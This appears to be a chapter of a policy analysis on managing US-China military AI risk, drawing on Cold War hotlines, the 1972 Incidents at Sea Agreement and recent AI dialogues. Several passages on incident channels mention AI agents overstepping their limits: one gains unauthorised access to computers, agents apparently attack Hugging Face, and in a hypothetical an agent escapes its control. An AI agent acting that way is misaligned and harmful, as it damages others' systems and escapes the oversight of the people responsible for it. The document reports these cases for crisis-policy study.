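With AI, it is hard to know what to rehearse. In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council notes a lack of concrete scenarios in which an AI error triggers or escalates a war. "We should do this homework before paying a terrible price," he says. The false report about a Chinese ship in 2026 could serve as a first scenario. Organisers could give a president or his advisers an alarming report in the standard format, let them order a response, and only then reveal that a chatbot had written it. They could run the game with many groups of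 officials, as Schneider and colleagues did with theirs, and check whether officials asked better questions the second time they played.

Presidents are busy and usually send deputies to crisis exercises, so the deputies gain the experience instead. An exercise can also alarm a rival. In November 1983 NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer, and some Soviet forces raised their readiness. Historians still dispute how seriously Soviet leaders took the exercise. Governments therefore have reason to tell their rivals before they rehearse a crisis.

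### The hotline

During the Cuban missile crisis, an important letter from Khrushchev took about twelve hours to reach Kennedy. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct teleprinter link between Washington and Moscow, which opened that August. Each side wrote in its own language and the other translated. This was slower than talking, but it gave officials a text they could study before they answered.

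Washington and Moscow first made serious use of the hotline in June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. On 8 June Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS Liberty, and an American carrier launched aircraft towards it. Soviet commanders could have mistaken the launch for American intervention in the war. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the aircraft were only going to investigate. A message like this directly addresses the problem of missing thresholds, because the other side no longer has to guess what an act means.

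Two days later the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, used the same hotline to threaten military action if Israel did not stop its advance into Syria, and Johnson moved the Sixth Fleet closer to the Syrian coast. A hotline can therefore carry threats as well as reassurance. Nobody knows how many wars it has prevented, since Soviet commanders might have drawn the right conclusion about the American aircraft without Johnson's message.

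### Rules for warships

In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships shadowed each other, cut across each other's bows and aimed guns at each other for practice. In May 1967 the American destroyer USS Walker collided with Soviet ships on two successive days in the Sea of Japan. A year later a Soviet bomber flew low past an American carrier in the Norwegian Sea and then crashed, killing its crew.

The Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in Moscow on 25 May 1972, set rules for how commanders should behave when their forces met at sea. They had to keep clear of the other side's formations, avoid simulating attacks on its ships, use agreed signals when manoeuvring close together, and give notice of exercises that might endanger others. Naval attachés handled complaints, so a near miss did not have to become a public dispute. Officers from both navies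 also met every year to review the latest incidents, so both sides had examined the same cases, which is rare between rivals.

According to the US Navy figures usually quoted, serious incidents fell from more than 100 a year in the late 1960s to about 40 in the year to mid-1983. In a 1985 article, Sean Lynn-Jones called the agreement a quiet success. A fall of 60 per cent is impressive, especially since relations between the two countries were worse in 1983 than in 1972.

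But the figures can't show how much of the fall the agreement caused. The two governments signed it at the same summit as their first treaties limiting nuclear arms, when both wanted better relations, so incidents might have fallen anyway. Negotiations had also begun after some unusually bad years, so some improvement was likely by chance. The navies themselves decided which incidents counted as serious. The totals also don't account for how often the ships met. The risk per encounter would have fallen by 80 per cent if they met twice as often in 1983 as in the late 1960s, but by only 20 per cent if they met half as often.

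The agreement also had limits that are relevant to AI. It set no minimum distance between ships and did not cover submerged submarines. In February 1988 Soviet vessels deliberately bumped two American warships that had entered Soviet territorial waters in the Black Sea. Both crews knew how to avoid a collision, but their governments disagreed about whether the Americans had a right to be there. Rules of this kind help prevent accidents and inadvertent escalation, but they do much less when one side deliberately provokes the other.

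### Showing a rival what a weapon can do

If two governments understand each other's actions but disagree about who would win, they need evidence that both accept, and a hotline won't help. In the earlier bargaining example, ten trials that both sides watched were just enough to make a settlement possible.

However, A must not choose which trials to show B based on their results. If A runs 30 trials in private and 18 succeed, it can show B ten successes and no failures. A trusting B would raise its estimate from 0.4 to 0.7, which is higher than A's own estimate of 0.65. A suspicious B would learn almost nothing, since even a mediocre weapon can succeed ten times if it is tested often enough. A could avoid this problem by announcing ten trials in advance and letting B watch them all.

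Under the 1991 START treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to exchange recordings of the data that their long-range missiles transmitted during test flights. The recordings were meant for checking compliance, but they also gave each side regular evidence about the other's weapons that the owner had not selected to make an impression.

Military AI is a harder case, because an enemy could use a record of targeting software's failed trials to work out which decoys to build. A government could hold the trials on old software or on an easy task, but then its rival would learn little about the system it fears. Disclosure therefore looks most useful when it helps both sides without exposing either one. For example, governments could describe how they test a system before deployment, or what a human must approve, without revealing where the system fails. That would reduce fears of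 an accident but do almost nothing to settle a disagreement about whose AI is better.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The agreements between the United States and China cover thresholds and accidents but do not address either side's strength. The first AI talks went badly. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), a large American delegation went to Switzerland in 2024 to discuss AI's dangers, but the Chinese treated runaway AI as an almost theoretical problem and turned the conversation to American export controls. Jake Sullivan, President Joe Biden's national security adviser, thinks the Chinese see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap.

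Even so, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Peru that November on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This covers only the decision itself, so both countries can still use AI for early warning, finding targets, or advising the person who decides. An officer could act on a false warning from a machine without violating the agreement. The Los Angeles Times describes the agreement more broadly, as keeping AI out of nuclear command and control.

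Talks resumed in 2026, partly because both governments were alarmed by what Anthropic's model Mythos could do to computer networks. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the first dialogue was held that September, during trade negotiations in the United States. Xi then visited Washington, and the two governments announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the White House called the subject "super intelligence", its preferred term for AI, and promised the next meeting by November.

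It is unclear whether that meeting took place. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to share testing methods and set up a direct way to alert each other to serious incidents. The Taiwanese outlet United Daily News reported that both governments had confirmed 27 November as the date. By early December there seemed to be no public report that they had met or agreed on anything.

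Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, but this was probably not the promised exchange, since a commentary on the Chinese news site Caixin still described the dialogue as forthcoming five days later. Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Such an agreement would go well beyond the 2024 nuclear statement, but VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included it. According to Centrum.cz's Czech news report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, China's foreign ministry said that AI should remain under human control but did not mention any limits on military systems.

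The same report asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation once or would have to confirm every strike. If one approval is enough, software could choose every target in a campaign of several weeks, and both governments could still claim to have kept their word. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it.

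Compliance would be hard to verify even with a detailed text. Inspectors can count missiles, but a country could show them a control room where a person presses a button, then replace the software the next day. A government that expects its rival to cheat also has less reason to keep the promise itself. The understanding may still have some value inside each military, because an officer who objects to an automated system can now cite his own president's promise.

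Some thinking about definitions happens outside government. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have brought together American and Chinese experts on AI and security since 2019. Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* includes an American and a Chinese author, who each discuss steps the two countries could take around acceptable uses of AI in national security. Unofficial experts can try out a definition and abandon it without embarrassing anyone, but they can't commit a government to it.

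### What an incident channel would have to do

An AI incident channel between the US and China needs an agreed definition of an incident. Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* suggest different thresholds. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's threshold would produce many more calls, which would give officials practice but might also lead them to ignore the calls.

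The Chinese commentary *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, from 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), lists similar questions for the November meeting. The two governments would have to define a major risk and decide which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information, and what happens if one of them stays silent. The commentary also gives a good reason to report even minor incidents: without notifications, nobody builds up the record needed to see how the risks are changing. The annual naval meetings after 1972 served much the same purpose.

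The governments must also know about an incident before they can report it. OpenAI did not conclude that its own agents were probably responsible for the attack on Hugging Face until a week after the attack ended. If the target had been a Chinese power company, officials in Washington would have had nothing useful to tell Beijing during that time. Triolo therefore thinks both countries first need rules requiring AI companies to report serious incidents to their own governments.

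A government that used a hotline to explain an accident might not be believed. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, thinks a hotline would be a step in the right direction, but says it is unclear how either government would assure the other that it was not attacking deliberately. An attacker would also have reason to call and claim an accident.

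In the earlier example of a discovered intrusion, a call from the intruder's government could change the victim's decision. During a crisis, the victim put the chance of an imminent attack at 25 per cent, and would act if it reached 20 per cent. Suppose the intruder's government phones to say that an AI agent has escaped its control. If an innocent government would always make this call and an attacker would make it half the time, the victim should lower its estimate to about 14 per cent and wait. If attackers would always call too, the estimate stays at 25 per cent. A better call would include something an attacker wouldn't want to give away, such as instructions for shutting the intruder out. If an innocent government would always supply these but only one attacker in ten would, the estimate falls to about 3 per cent.

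Such instructions might reveal how the agent got in, which the intelligence agencies of the country that built it may want to keep secret. Triolo says the channel's durability will depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. They would find it easier to agree on this in a quiet year than during a crisis over Taiwan.

### How far the Cold War is a guide

In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026), Erica Lonergan, who co-wrote the 2019 article on cyber operations as Erica Borghard, regards these arrangements as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps meant to reduce misunderstanding between rivals. She warns against judging them as arms control, because they have no enforcement or verification and would not slow either country's AI development or change the balance between the two countries. As confidence-building measures, the hotline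 and the naval agreement are reasonable models. Like the Cold War superpowers, the United States and China are competing hard but share a fear of losing control. Lonergan cites a 2021 position paper in which China warned that military AI could lead to strategic miscalculation and the escalation of conflicts.

Lonergan also expects the politics and the technology to create new difficulties as well as new opportunities. China's leaders see AI partly as a threat to the Communist Party's rule, so an American official and a Chinese one may not mean the same thing by a security risk. Enforcement could also be harder with uncrewed vessels. The Americans could photograph a Soviet captain who steered across an American ship's bow. If an uncrewed boat does the same, a photograph won't show whether an officer, a software fault or jamming was to blame.

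In a 2021 CNAS report, Horowitz and Scharre proposed an international agreement on autonomous incidents, modelled on the 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement. It would set rules for how uncrewed ships, aircraft and vehicles behave near another country's forces, and give governments a regular way to discuss what went wrong. Because the rules would apply to behaviour, governments could tell whether a drone had come too close without inspecting its software, and the rules would still apply after every update. Navies with no experience of a machine would also know what to expect from it.

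Machines could follow such rules more consistently than crews do, because a navy can install a corrected program on every boat but has to train each new captain. A faulty program would spread just as quickly, and several boats could then make the same dangerous manoeuvre on the same day, which would look coordinated. The agreement would also do little about AI that doesn't operate vehicles, such as software that ranks targets or advises a president.

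The most serious objection is that China has not reliably used the existing channels between the two militaries. After an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan in April 2001, the American ambassador could not get Chinese officials to take his calls for hours. In August 2022 Beijing cancelled several military dialogues to protest against a visit to Taiwan by the Speaker of the US House of Representatives. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. American officials say that their Chinese counterparts have compared crisis channels to seat belts, which encourage a reckless driver to speed. China therefore has a reason not to answer, since uncertainty about its response may keep American ships and aircraft further away.

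Rules haven't always helped either. The United States and China agreed on rules for encounters at sea and in the air in 2014 and 2015. The Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in the two years to autumn 2023, more than in the decade before. American officials reported fewer after Biden and Xi met that November, although the rules had not changed. Apparently, Chinese pilots already knew how to fly safely and did so when their leaders wanted them to. An agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems would run into the same problem if either government found it useful to let its drones operate dangerously.

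Regular contact is still useful for incidents that neither side intends. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that American and Chinese defence officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communications, and that a maritime working group met in Shanghai later that month to discuss unsafe encounters. The two militaries are also working on a memorandum about preventing accidents, but progress has been slow, partly because American officials are divided over it.
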